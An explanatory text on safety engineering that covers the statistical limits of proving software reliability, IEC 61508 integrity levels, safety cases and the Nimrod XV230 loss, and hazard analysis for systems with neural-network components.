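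Suppose that engineers test the trip's software with simulated rises in pressure, and that it has a probability *p* of failing on each one. If the tests are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest acceptable PFD for the vessel's trip is 0.005. To be 99% confident of meeting it, the engineers need a run of successes so long that a program with a PFD of 0.005 would have at most a 1% chance of getting through:

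(1 − 0.005)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.01

*n* ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.995 ≈ 918.7

So they need 919 demands without a failure. At ten minutes each, the tests would take less than a week.

The software can't be allowed the whole 0.005, because the hardware fails too. The hardware in the single-channel trip already accounts for about 0.0044, which leaves only 0.0006 for the software and raises the number of test demands to about 7,700, or 53 days of testing. The hardware in the two-channel trip leaves about 0.0045 for the software, even if both channels run the same program, so about 1,000 demands are enough.

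An aircraft's flight controls work continuously, so the calculation uses hours instead of demands. With a constant failure rate *λ*, the chance of no failure in *t* hours is e<sup>−*λt*</sup>. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours,

e<sup>−*λt*</sup> ≤ 0.01

*t* ≥ ln 100 / 10<sup>−9</sup> ≈ 4.6 billion hours

The fleet of 1,000 airliners in the earlier example would need about 1,500 years to reach that total, without a single failure.

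Both results depend on generous assumptions. The tests must present the same situations as real use, in the same proportions. One test must not affect the next, the chance of failure must stay constant, and somebody must notice every failure. Nobody may change the program, because a corrected program is a new one and its testing has to start again. A test plan for the trip that allows one failure needs 1,325 demands instead of 919. Realistic testing is the hardest of these conditions to meet. At Tyler the failure occurred only if someone corrected an entry within eight seconds, so a careful tester who typed slowly could have run the machine for years without seeing it.

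If each of the 500 Tyler patients had about 20 treatments, their record gives 99% confidence that the chance of an overdose was below about 1 in 2,200 per treatment. Supporting AECL's figure of 10<sup>−11</sup> in the same way would take about 460 billion treatments.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, look for ways around this problem and find none for systems like flight controls. Even if engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight.

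Engineers might instead track how a program's failure rate falls as they remove bugs, and extend the trend. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to less than 0.001 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli calculate that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target for flight controls, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. They make an exception for a system that receives a new input only once a month but that engineers can test in a tenth of a second, which would need just 16 days of testing. Protections that rarely have to act, such as the vessel's trip, benefit in the same way.

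A long run without failures is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to think. Suppose an engineer initially considers every failure rate equally plausible for a program. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance that it will survive another *s* hours is *t* / (*t* + *s*). A program that has run for 10,000 hours without failing has an even chance of surviving 10,000 more, and about a 1-in-100,000 chance of surviving another billion. Better evidence about how the team wrote the program would improve these odds, but someone has to judge by how much.

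Littlewood and Strigini (1993) say in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the requirements for critical software often lie near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. They add that developers do not usually supply a rigorous demonstration for the most critical software.

### SILs and failure rates

Since testing can support only modest claims, much of the evidence for critical software concerns how the team worked. Depending on the SIL, IEC 61508 advises against a given method, takes no position on it, recommends it or highly recommends it. Graydon explains that developers who skip a highly recommended method have to justify this to their assessors.

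Critics object that nobody has shown that these methods deliver the failure rates attached to each level. A team that follows the SIL 3 rules may claim a PFD below 0.001, but the rules cover reviews, tests and documents, while the PFD predicts what will happen in the plant. Checking that the rules deliver such rates would require many programs from each level, with full records of how often they had to act and how often they failed. At the highest levels, failures would be too rare to count. Ladkin (2005) recommends giving up claims of extremely low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. Littlewood holds in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels people can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that the costly analyses behind claims of very improbable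 accidents are "so often wrong".

One reply is that a SIL is meant to make teams work harder where more is at stake, not to measure software's failure rate. Reviews and tests do catch mistakes, which is a good reason to require them. But an analyst who enters 0.0006 in the fault tree for the trip's software because the team followed the SIL 2 rules is using a figure that nobody has measured.

Another reply is to test the software statistically. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly for the final validation of SIL 4 software, while recognising that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. How difficult depends on the kind of system. For a protection system that acts on demand, showing that it meets the least strict SIL 4 target, a PFD of 0.0001, takes about 46,000 test demands.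 One test rig could run these in a little under a year if each took ten minutes. For a system that works continuously, the least strict SIL 4 target is 10<sup>−8</sup> failures an hour, which would take about 50,000 years of testing to demonstrate.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that developers should measure software reliability wherever practical. Because it isn't always practical, standards are unlikely to require it, and a team that only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce the risk. This advice is easy to accept for the vessel, because a few weeks of simulated demands would provide evidence of the software's reliability where there is now only a guess.

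Where testing isn't feasible, assessors can ask experts, but experts disagree. Graydon describes a study in which Bloomfield and colleagues asked twelve experts how likely a particular system was to fail. Three doubters gave it a very high failure rate, and the average estimates of the other nine ranged over two or three orders of magnitude, enough to span several SILs.

An expert's own uncertainty also matters. Bloomfield and colleagues represent it with a lognormal curve, which has a long tail towards high failure rates. If the curve's spread is *σ*, its average is exp(1.5*σ*<sup>2</sup>) times the most believable value. For example, if the expert considers a PFD of 0.003 most believable, which is in SIL 2, and *σ* = 1, the average is about 0.013, which is in SIL 1.

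### What the third edition changes

Some of the confusion comes from using "SIL" for several things. As Graydon points out, people use SILs to state how much confidence they need in a safety claim, how much they need in each component, and how much the evidence provides. The current edition of IEC 61508 already has a separate term for the last of these, systematic capability, which grades from 1 to 4 the confidence that a component's development has kept systematic failures under control. According to IEC, the forthcoming third edition clarifies the difference between the SIL that a safety function requires and the systematic capability that a component has achieved.

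Suppose the vessel's owner buys a logic unit with a systematic capability of 3. A salesman might call it "a SIL 3 controller", but installing it does not make the trip SIL 3, because with a single sensor and switch the trip's PFD is still about 0.0044, which is in SIL 2. The clearer wording should make this mistake less common. The critics' objections remain, because systematic capability is still a judgement about how a team worked, and nobody has measured the link to failure rates.

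The new edition also has more detailed requirements for people's competence and for the independence of those who check the work. IEC has clarified the rules on traceability and added a reference to development tools such as compilers. The 2025 draft of the software part has a mandatory annex on how far developers can trust these tools. This fills a gap in arguments like the proof for the vessel's trip, which gives little assurance if the compiler translates the code wrongly.

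The final vote on the first two parts, which cover general requirements and complete systems, closed on 13 November 2026. In mid-November a standards catalogue still listed both as in development, so the 2010 edition remained in force.

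## How safety cases go wrong, and whether they work

Premise 6 is that the system operates in the conditions the analysis covered. Nobody can settle this before the plant starts up, because it depends on how people will run and maintain the plant for decades.

### Changes after approval

The heated vessel's safety case could be accurate on the day the regulator accepts it and wrong a year later. Any of these changes would be enough:

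| Change at the plant | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|
| The owner starts heating a liquid that leaves a sticky residue | The relief valve fails to open on only one occasion in a hundred |
| A busy technician skips the yearly tests | A hidden failure lasts a year at most |
| Damp corrodes the base of the vessel | The wall can hold 12 bar |
| A contractor connects a second vessel to the relief pipe | The pipe can carry away all the vapour |
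| The operator leaves the trip bypassed overnight | The trip is working whenever the heater is on |

A device's average PFD grows in proportion to the time between tests, so missing one year's tests doubles the PFD of both the trip and the relief valve. The rupture frequency then rises fourfold, from 4.4 to about 18 per million years, against a target of 5. Ageing makes this worse because the failure rate is no longer steady but increases as devices get old.

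The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, from Britain's military aviation regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, contrasts airliners with military aircraft, whose use changes more. Airlines fly in stable, well-understood conditions, so the manufacturer, the maintenance firm and the airline can each argue that their own part is safe. Military aircraft take on new and sometimes dangerous tasks, so the regulator wants one argument that covers the aircraft, its crew and its surroundings.

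Companies rely on safeguards such as a hazard log and change control to keep a case accurate. The hazard log gives each hazard an owner and a status, and an entry should stay open until there is evidence that the mitigation works. Under change control, anyone who wants to alter the plant or its use must first submit the change to an engineer. The engineer identifies the claims it affects, has the team repeat that part of the analysis, and then approves or refuses the change. For the new liquid, the team would have to repeat the HAZOP of the relief pipe and recalculate the PFD of the valve.

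Change control works only if people recognise a change when they make one. A new liquid is an obvious change, but people don't fill in a change form when the only technician who understands the trip retires. Procedures also fail because people ignore them. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* lists missing or ignored change procedures alongside leaders without a real commitment to safety.

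Incident reports can reveal the changes that nobody noticed. The vessel's calculation assumes that the controller drives the pressure up once in ten years. Suppose the trip has to stop a genuine rise in pressure three times in the first year. The chance of three or more such events in a year would be about 1 in 6,500 if the assumption were right, so the analysts should conclude that it is wrong. They can do this only if the operator reports each event instead of just resetting the trip and carrying on.

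### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew received fire and smoke warnings eleven minutes later, declared an emergency and turned towards Kandahar. They could not reach the fire, and that part of the fuselage had no automatic extinguishers. The aircraft broke up about six minutes after the first warning, killing all 14 people on board.

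Enemy forces near the crash site cut the investigation short, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. The investigators had photographs and the aircraft's recording equipment. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a hot-air duct had undoubtedly ignited the fire. It judged an overflow during refuelling to be the most likely source of the fuel, and a leak from a coupling between fuel pipes the next most likely.

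The danger had built up over twenty years:

1. In about 1969 the original manufacturer fitted the cross-feed duct, which carried air at around 400 degrees through the bottom of the fuselage, close to fuel pipes.
2. In about 1979 British Aerospace added an extra air-conditioning unit that took its air from this duct, which was then routinely hot throughout a flight.
3. In about 1989 British Aerospace permanently fitted equipment for refuelling in the air, which crews had first used during the Falklands War in 1982. During refuelling, a valve on one tank could release fuel, which ran back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped in again near the duct.

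The valve and duct worked as their designers intended. The Military Aviation Authority says it is at least as likely as not that nothing on the aircraft failed, which would make the accident similar to the Warsaw and Moscow landings.

New regulations in 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took about four years and was complete by 2005. It contained several claims that were false:

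| Claim in the safety case | Condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The duct was in use only while the engines were starting | The duct was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the outside of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places, and some parts had none |
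| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

If the claimed leak rate applied to a whole aircraft, about 3,000 Nimrods would have to fly day and night to produce one leak a fortnight. The rate may have been for a single coupling, and each aircraft has many, but the Military Aviation Authority still calls it far too optimistic.

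The analysts did record the fire risk from the duct, as H73 in the hazard log. BAE Systems left H73 "Open" and "Unclassified". In all, the company left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. The Review found that it deliberately did not tell its customer how many remained open or unclassified when it handed over the work. QinetiQ's representatives approved the work without reading any of the company's reports. The ministry's team later classified H73 as "Tolerable".

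Haddon-Cave put much of this down to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weak evidence because crews had used the permanent refuelling equipment for only about half of that time, the aircraft were getting older, and the RAF was flying them more heavily in Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan. There had also been a clear warning in November 2004, when a duct ruptured on another Nimrod.

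The organisation was under strain too. The Review describes a 1998 report that warned of low staffing and declining experience in the Nimrod fleet. The ministry's logistics organisation was meanwhile trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years. Delays to the replacement aircraft kept XV230 flying when it would otherwise probably have been scrapped or awaiting conversion.

The Review says that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. Such judgements are easier in hindsight, but the analysts could have found several of the errors at the time. Any crew member could have told them that the duct was hot throughout the flight. Yet nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, had any part in the safety case, and few knew it existed. The full safety case was accessible only from one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

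The aircraft had changed over the decades, and the safety case was the first systematic opportunity to find out what the changes had done. But the people who prepared it documented an aircraft they assumed was safe, so the case was already wrong when the ministry accepted it.

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", keeping them short, writing them in-house and giving operators and maintainers a major role. He repeated the advice to the nuclear industry eight years later, in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). Many of the problems were already known from Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which heard that outside consultants wrote safety cases that staff did not use, and that auditors checked paperwork instead of what happened in practice. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use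 them properly.

### Leveson's criticism and the replies

The 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig led to calls for the United States to adopt something like Britain's offshore regime. Nancy Leveson, an expert consultant to the presidential commission on the disaster, read everything she could find on safety cases, and in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) she argued against requiring them. Peter Wilkinson replied in a review of her paper (2011, revised 2014). He was partly defending his own work, since he had helped develop the British offshore regime at HSE and was the principal architect of Australia's offshore regulator.

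Leveson's main objection is confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. An engineer asked to show that the vessel is safe will collect successful tests of the trip, while one asked to find out how it could kill someone is more likely to ask who calibrated the gauge. In a 2014 mailing-list post summarising her arguments, she wrote that this bias had led to errors in most of the published safety cases she had seen.

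Wilkinson accepts the problem and says it is why the British and Australian regimes require the regulator to challenge safety cases rigorously. Another contributor to the mailing list agrees with Leveson about the bias but thinks it affects every kind of regulation, because someone who ticks off a list of mandatory rules can also see compliance where there is none. This contributor also gives one example from personal experience, which concerns organisation more than safety. On a three-year railway project with 50 people, the contributor found a safety case a clear way to communicate with the rail authority and to keep track of the work as staff came and went.

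A related complaint is that developers write the safety case after finishing the design, when changing anything is expensive. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) denies that this always happens. The Ministry of Defence's official guidance, *Safety Cases During the Project Life Cycle* (2011), calls for an outline case at the concept stage, when there is little technical data. But Timothy Kelly, who devised the six-step method for building arguments, observed that many cases are written after the design. He called one result the "apologetic safety case", which explains why a system that doesn't quite work as intended is acceptable anyway.

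Safety cases are also hard for regulators to assess. An inspector can check a rule such as "fit a relief valve" by looking at the vessel, but has to understand the whole plant to judge an argument that a different protection is just as good. Wilkinson thinks Leveson pays too little attention to this. He says British and Australian offshore regulators seemed to have higher status and pay than American ones, at least in the past. His reply helps explain how a safety case regime can succeed, but it also means a country without such regulators would gain much less from adopting one.

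Leveson suggests the safety programme for American nuclear submarines as an alternative. Wilkinson answers that detailed rules can cover all of those submarines because one organisation runs them and there are only a few classes. Offshore installations range from floating drilling rigs to fixed platforms, many companies operate them, and even platforms that look similar usually differ in design and equipment.

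The sharpest disagreement is over whether safety cases reduce accidents. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates". Wilkinson says that she gave no source and that published North Sea figures do not support her claim. However, the figures he cites begin only in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case rules took effect, so they cannot show whether the rules reduced accidents. Injury statistics would not resolve the disagreement either, because a platform with few slips and falls can still be at risk of an explosion, and major disasters are too rare for a reliable comparison.

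Leveson's claim about accident rates is therefore unproven, and so is the opposite claim. Her point about bias is much stronger, and Habli and colleagues, who work at the university where GSN began, consider it credible. Hawkins's method partly addresses this bias by making authors look for flaws in their own arguments, but an author who wants the argument to succeed may not look thoroughly.

### Looking for reasons to doubt

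A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim in a safety case, or to doubt that the evidence supports it. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a small drone whose makers claim it can fly safely in the current wind. A defeater for this claim is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up.

A claim can be open to doubt in several ways. Suppose that the vessel's owner claims that the relief valve will lift at 11 bar, and cites a successful workshop test:

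- The claim may be false, because residue has stuck the valve shut since the test.
- The evidence may be false, because the workshop's gauge read 5 bar low and the valve really lifted at 16.
- The evidence may be true but not support the claim, because the workshop tested the valve cold and it has to work hot.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed eliminative argumentation, in which confidence in a claim grows as people find and remove reasons to doubt it. Fifty more tests with the same gauge would add almost nothing, because they would leave all three doubts in place. One test with a gauge from another workshop would remove the second doubt, and one test on the hot vessel would remove the third.

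The residue hazard takes more work to assess. When the owner proposes the new liquid, a chemist objects that it may leave a residue that sticks the valve shut between yearly tests. The owner produces the supplier's data sheet, which lists no residue at the vessel's working temperature. The chemist points out that the metal next to the heater is much hotter than the liquid, so the data sheet does not rule out residue there. They agree to run a trial on a small test vessel, and when they take its valve apart after four months, they find a sticky film.

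The doubt was justified, so the owner has to change the plant or its maintenance. With yearly tests, the relief valve's PFD of 0.01 corresponds to one hidden failure in fifty years. If the film makes the valve stick five times as often, its PFD rises to about 0.05 and the rupture frequency rises to 22 in a million per year. Testing the valve every ten weeks would bring both figures back to roughly where they were.

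The owner could instead fit a thin metal disc below the valve to keep the liquid away from it. The disc bursts when the pressure below it is 11 bar higher than the pressure above it. This creates a new defeater, because a pinhole in the disc could let pressure build up in the gap between the disc and the valve. With 2 bar in the gap, the disc would not burst until the vessel reached 13 bar, which is above the design limit. A pressure gauge on the gap would reveal the leak if somebody read it.

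Counting defeaters does not produce a probability. An owner who has removed two doubts out of three is not 67% sure of the valve, because the remaining doubt could be the only one that matters, and nobody can count the doubts that no one has raised. The method does give a sceptical reviewer a specific task, who would otherwise have to judge whether a long document is convincing.

Gohar and colleagues surveyed 46 papers to find out how people record defeaters. They conclude that current practice is largely ad hoc. Records often omit who raised a doubt, what prompted it, or why someone dismissed it, so a later auditor cannot tell whether the answer was any good. The team turned these gaps into 16 criteria and designed a standard card to meet them. A card for the residue might look like this:

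| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the doubt? | Residue may stick the relief valve shut between tests |
| Who raised it? | The plant's chemist, while reviewing the change request |
| When? | Before the first use of the new liquid |
| Where does it apply? | To the relief valve, with this liquid only |
| Why does it matter? | Ruptures could reach 22 in a million a year, against a target of 5 |
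| How is the owner dealing with it? | Testing the valve every ten weeks; reviewing the interval if a test finds a stuck valve or if the liquid or temperature changes; accepting some risk that the film builds up faster than expected |

The last entry is especially useful for premise 6 because it lists the events that should make someone reconsider the argument. But people can only list the events they foresee, and the card only helps if someone reads it and acts on it. The Nimrod's hazard log recorded that H73 needed more work, but the people who approved the case did not act on it.

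The evidence for the cards is still slight. Gohar and colleagues tried them on two systems themselves, but have not yet studied whether the cards help other people find more flaws. Their account of current practice comes from published papers and their own experience, so it may not describe what companies do in private.

### Evidence on whether safety cases work

Habli and colleagues call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". They found hardly any serious research on whether companies would improve safety more by spending the money and effort on something else. All three have helped to develop or teach safety case methods, so they had little incentive to exaggerate the problem.

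The main study, written for NASA by Rinehart and colleagues in 2017, collected seven claims about assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases. The claims include that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, allocate responsibility better and offer an efficient route to certification. But the study relied on earlier literature, which contained very little systematic testing, and on interviews about people's own experiences. Habli and colleagues found accounts of large projects that had used safety cases successfully, but described them as little more than detailed anecdotes. Those projects might have been just as successful without safety cases.

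Wilkinson draws on a 2003 report by the consultancy Vectra, which reviewed writing on the perceived benefits and drawbacks of the British regime. Vectra found good support for the view that the rules had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never before examined their operations in such a structured way. Opinions were mixed on whether the rules improved safety culture, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

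Those findings mostly concern hazard analysis, which is only part of a safety case. A company that lists its hazards for the first time will probably find some it had missed, whether or not it then writes an argument. The experiments and industrial comparisons of HAZOP, FMEA and STPA measured what analysts found, not the value of arranging the results into claims. The oil platform's owners discovered the missing shutdown valves through analysis they did while preparing the safety case, but a rule requiring only the analysis might have achieved the same.

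There is much less evidence about the effect of writing the argument down. Tenbergen's experiments with hazard diagrams are the closest to a test, but they measured the quality of reviews, not the safety of the systems. The Nimrod disaster is evidence that a written argument can do harm when the analysis beneath it is poor, since the false claim about fire suppression could have discouraged people from looking further. But one disaster can't show how often this happens, or how many dangers other safety cases have revealed.

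Better evidence would be difficult to obtain. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and none will pay to develop the same aircraft twice, once with a safety case and once without. Habli and colleagues therefore recommend comparing rival explanations of how a safety case might help or hinder. Constructing an argument by hand may help engineers understand their system better, in which case software that generates the argument automatically would save money but remove the benefit. Writing the argument may instead take experienced people away from the analysis. Researchers could look for signs of either effect by observing engineers at work.

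A smaller experiment could test the written argument directly. Researchers could give two groups of experienced reviewers the same analysis of the same plant, containing a dozen deliberate errors. One group would receive it as an ordinary set of reports, and the other would also receive an explicit argument. If the second group found more of the errors in the same time, that would be good evidence that the argument helps reviewers. It would not show whether companies correct the errors that reviewers find.

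## What a neural network changes in hazards, causes and protections

A neural network is a long formula with anything from thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets their values, so nobody writes the rules that the network follows. In supervised learning, a training program runs the network on examples with known answers and adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors. In reinforcement learning, the network tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and the program adjusts the numbers to increase a score called the reward.

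A safety case for a system with a learned component needs the same six premises. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that established safety methods still apply to autonomous systems but need additions, especially where a network perceives the surroundings or makes decisions. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) explain in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* that such components are hard to assure because engineers tend to use machine learning for tasks they cannot easily specify, and because people usually cannot interpret the network's internal logic.

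### The same hazards in open surroundings

Premise 1 looks easy at first. Replacing the heated vessel's controller with a neural network doesn't change the vessel's four hazards, because they come from the energy and materials in the plant. A driverless car can leave its lane or hit a pedestrian, as any car can.

The surroundings cause more trouble. McDermid and colleagues point to London's Docklands Light Railway, whose trains run automatically and have a good safety record. Barriers keep people off the tracks and signals control the other trains, but a road has no such protection. Engineers often choose a neural network because the surroundings are too varied for hand-written rules, so learned components tend to appear where premise 1 is hardest to support.

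A human driver also fills in details that nobody specified. Someone asked to drive from York to London knows to make way for an ambulance, but the developers of a driverless car have to think of the ambulance in advance. McDermid and colleagues note that driverless cars have not always given way to emergency services.

Developers can define the conditions in which the system should work and then look for hazards one scenario at a time. Hazards depend on context, so a humanoid robot that helps residents of a retirement home brings different hazards from a physically identical one in a factory. Developers must also plan for the system to leave its intended conditions, for example when a car meets a sudden rainstorm, because nobody can guarantee that it will stay within them.

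This makes the search manageable but not complete. The earlier example of a car's malfunctions had 1,200 combinations of fault, road, weather and manoeuvre. Adding five shades of pedestrian clothing and five kinds of background would raise that to 30,000, and someone would still have to realise that clothing matters. McDermid and colleagues list whether the scenarios are sufficient as a separate concern.

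Designers can instead restrict the surroundings. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a proposed test in which a network would fly one aircraft into formation with another, flown by a human pilot. The test would take place in daylight and clear weather, between fixed altitudes, with no other traffic nearby except an aircraft taking photographs. The altitude limits rule out hitting the ground. If an aircraft outside the test flew too close, a safety pilot on board would take over from the network. These restrictions shorten the list of hazards, but premise 6 then depends on people enforcing them. Hobbs and colleagues say an operational aircraft would need a much wider analysis.

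### Harm with no fault present

Premise 2 is harder, because a network can contribute to an accident while every part of the system works as its developers intended. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", addresses this problem.

The standard calls the underlying weaknesses insufficiencies. The developers' description of what the car should do may be incomplete or wrong (an insufficiency of specification), or the equipment may not do the job well enough in some conditions (a performance insufficiency). Neither causes harm until a triggering condition occurs. For example, a camera that works poorly in glare is harmless until the car drives towards a low sun. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who trusts the lane-keeping function and stops watching the road.

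Conventional control systems also have insufficiencies. The Warsaw airliner's rule for unlocking its thrust reversers was an insufficiency of specification, and the triggering condition was a wet runway on which the wheels did not spin up. An engineer could read that rule and ask when it would be wrong, but a network has no such rule to read, so analysts have to find most of its insufficiencies by testing it or by thinking about how the developers trained it.

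Smith and colleagues use two questions to distinguish what they call hazard contribution modes, the ways in which a network's output can contribute to a hazard.

- *Is the output accurate?* It is accurate if it is close enough to the correct answer or, in reinforcement learning, to the action that earns the highest reward.
- *Is the output expected?* It is expected if it resembles what the developers saw when they validated the network and what they anticipate in service.

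This gives four modes:

| | Accurate output | Output with error |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | A lane-keeping network correctly measures the distance to a line, but road workers have removed that line and only traces remain. The car drifts into the next lane. | Small sensor errors add up, so the network places the edge of the lane farther away than it is. A steering correction takes the car over the line. |
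| **Unexpected** | A network on an unmanned aircraft banks left to avoid a head-on collision, as earned the highest reward in training. The rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right, and the other pilot does. | A pedestrian in dark clothing stands against a dark background in poor light. The network misses the pedestrian and the car does not brake. |

An FMEA of the lane-keeping network would list a missing distance and a wrong distance as failures, but probably not an accurate distance to a line that has been removed. Improving the network's accuracy would not help, because the network would only measure the distance to that line more precisely.

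Accuracy, compliance with the requirement and safety are different properties. Suppose a distance estimate counts as accurate if it is within 5 cm, and the requirement allows an error of 20 cm. If a wide vehicle on a narrow road has only 15 cm to spare, an error of 10 cm is inaccurate but safe, while an error of 18 cm meets the requirement but puts a wheel over the line.

The modes need different remedies. If analysts know that removed markings are dangerous, developers can add pictures of them to the training data and penalise the network for following them. Developers can control errors by working out how large an error the vehicle can tolerate and building that limit into training and tests. Unexpected outputs are harder to prevent because developers cannot collect examples of situations they have not thought of. Smith and colleagues therefore rely more on detecting these outputs in service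 and on other protections that limit the harm.

They suggest insufficient validation and dataset shift as two particular causes of unexpected outputs. Dataset shift is a difference between the training data and the conditions in service. For instance, the aircraft's simulator might have included too few head-on encounters at short range.

The distinction between accurate and inaccurate outputs is the more useful half of the scheme because it leads analysts to look for accidents that better accuracy would not prevent. Whether an output was expected depends on what the developers had in mind, so two teams could classify the same accident differently. Smith and colleagues concede that the expected and unexpected modes differ little conceptually. Their examples are illustrations, and they don't claim the list of causes is complete. Like FMEA, the method covers one component at a time and leaves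 interactions to another analysis.

### Adapting HAZOP and STPA

A HAZOP team looks for deviations in quantities such as pressure and flow, but many causes of a network's bad behaviour arise months before it is switched on. Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues extended the method to cover these causes in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022). They analysed an underwater vehicle, which uses a camera and a network to find its dock, at three levels: the whole system, the process of building the network, and the functions inside the network.

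At the system level, the study resembles an ordinary HAZOP. If the camera sends no data, the vehicle takes no action and the current carries it off course. A separate acoustic guidance system would reduce that danger. At the next level, the study treats steps such as data collection and labelling as nodes, and gives some guide words new meanings. *Less* means too little data, and *part of* means an incomplete definition or setting. The study finds that people may mislabel the training pictures, which makes the network less accurate. It also covers attacks, including deliberate contamination of the training data.

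The same approach works for a network that controls the heated vessel:

| Step in building the network | Guide word | Deviation | Possible effect on the vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Less | There are few records of cold starts | The network overheats the liquid on winter mornings |
| Collecting data | Other than | The records come from a sensor that read 5 bar low | The network learns a wrong link between temperature and pressure, and keeps it after the technician corrects the sensor |
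| Setting the reward | Part of | The reward depends on heating speed but not on pressure | The network runs the vessel just below 10 bar, where the trip would stop the heating |
| Installing the network | Other than | The real heater is stronger than the one in the simulator | The pressure climbs faster than it did in training |

The error in the second row can also occur with a conventional controller, where replacing the faulty gauge and recalibrating the sensor would remove it. With a neural network, the error has become part of the network itself, so only retraining will remove it.

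Qi and colleagues call problems such as inaccurate predictions "latent hazards", but they are causes under the definition used for the vessel. Their published example covers only the vehicle's perception. They also developed and tried the method themselves, so the example doesn't show how many causes another team would find or miss.

McDermid and colleagues divide the analysis differently. They use a modified HAZOP to find errors in the system's picture of the world, which can come from poor visibility, the limits of a sensor or the characteristics of the network. In a separate analysis, they assume that this picture is perfect and look for bad decisions. The first analysis would reveal the missed pedestrian, and the second would reveal the aircraft that banks left. An analyst who studied only perception might not check whether the aircraft follows the rules of the air.

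STPA needs less change at the start, because it begins with commands and does not depend on what is inside the controller. A command to heat the vessel when the pressure is already too high is unsafe whether it comes from a program or a network. The analysis changes when analysts ask why the command might occur. They can look for a faulty condition in the code of a hand-written program, but for a network they have to consider the reward, the training data and the difference between the simulator and the plant.

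Hobbs and colleagues used STPA before anyone had designed the aircraft's network in detail. They examined commands passing between the ground station, the pilot of the lead aircraft and the equipment on the other aircraft, and turned the results into safety requirements. They describe this as the first use of STPA on a neural-network controller with an independent safety system. Researchers are still adapting STPA to neural-network controllers. *RL-STPA*, from April 2026, notes that STPA's steps correspond clearly to the engineered parts of a traditional system, but that analysts have to reinterpret them for controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

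### The vessel with a learned controller

Premise 3 sets the acceptable risk at 5 ruptures in a million years. This target stays the same for a neural network, because a rupture is just as deadly to someone standing beside the vessel whichever kind of controller caused it.

Removing a human can make the requirements stricter, though. Suppose a fault in a car could kill (S3) in a common situation (E4), but almost any driver could control it (C1). These ratings add up to 8, which requires ASIL B. If the car has no driver and nobody else can prevent the crash, controllability becomes C3, the total rises to 10, and the same fault requires ASIL D.

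For premise 4, suppose that the owner replaces only the vessel's controller. The single-channel trip and the relief valve stay as they are, with their own PFDs of 0.0044 and 0.01. If the network drives the pressure up 0.1 times a year, like the old controller, the rupture frequency stays at 4.4 in a million, which meets the target. The calculation doesn't require anyone to understand the network. But if the network really drives the pressure up once a year, the result is

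1 × 0.0044 × 0.01 = 0.000044 times a year

This is 44 in a million, about nine times the target. Conventional protections can therefore make a poorly understood controller acceptable, but only if someone can put an upper limit on how often those protections will have to act.

That limit is hard to justify. Records of similar controllers support the old figure of 0.1, but a new network has no such records. Its mistakes are also systematic, so their rate depends on how often the plant produces the inputs that trigger them. A new liquid or a cold winter could raise the rate tenfold without any change to the network.

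The owner could design for the pessimistic figure by fitting the two-channel trip, whose PFD is 0.00046. Even with one dangerous rise in pressure a year, the rupture frequency would be

1 × 0.00046 × 0.01 = 0.0000046 times a year

The owner could then use the trip's log to check whether the pessimism was necessary. If the true rate were 1 a year, the chance of five years without a genuine rise in pressure would be less than 1%. Five years without one would be good evidence that the rate was lower, but would not establish a rate of 0.1 a year. The owner can learn this way because the other two protections make the network's mistakes survivable.

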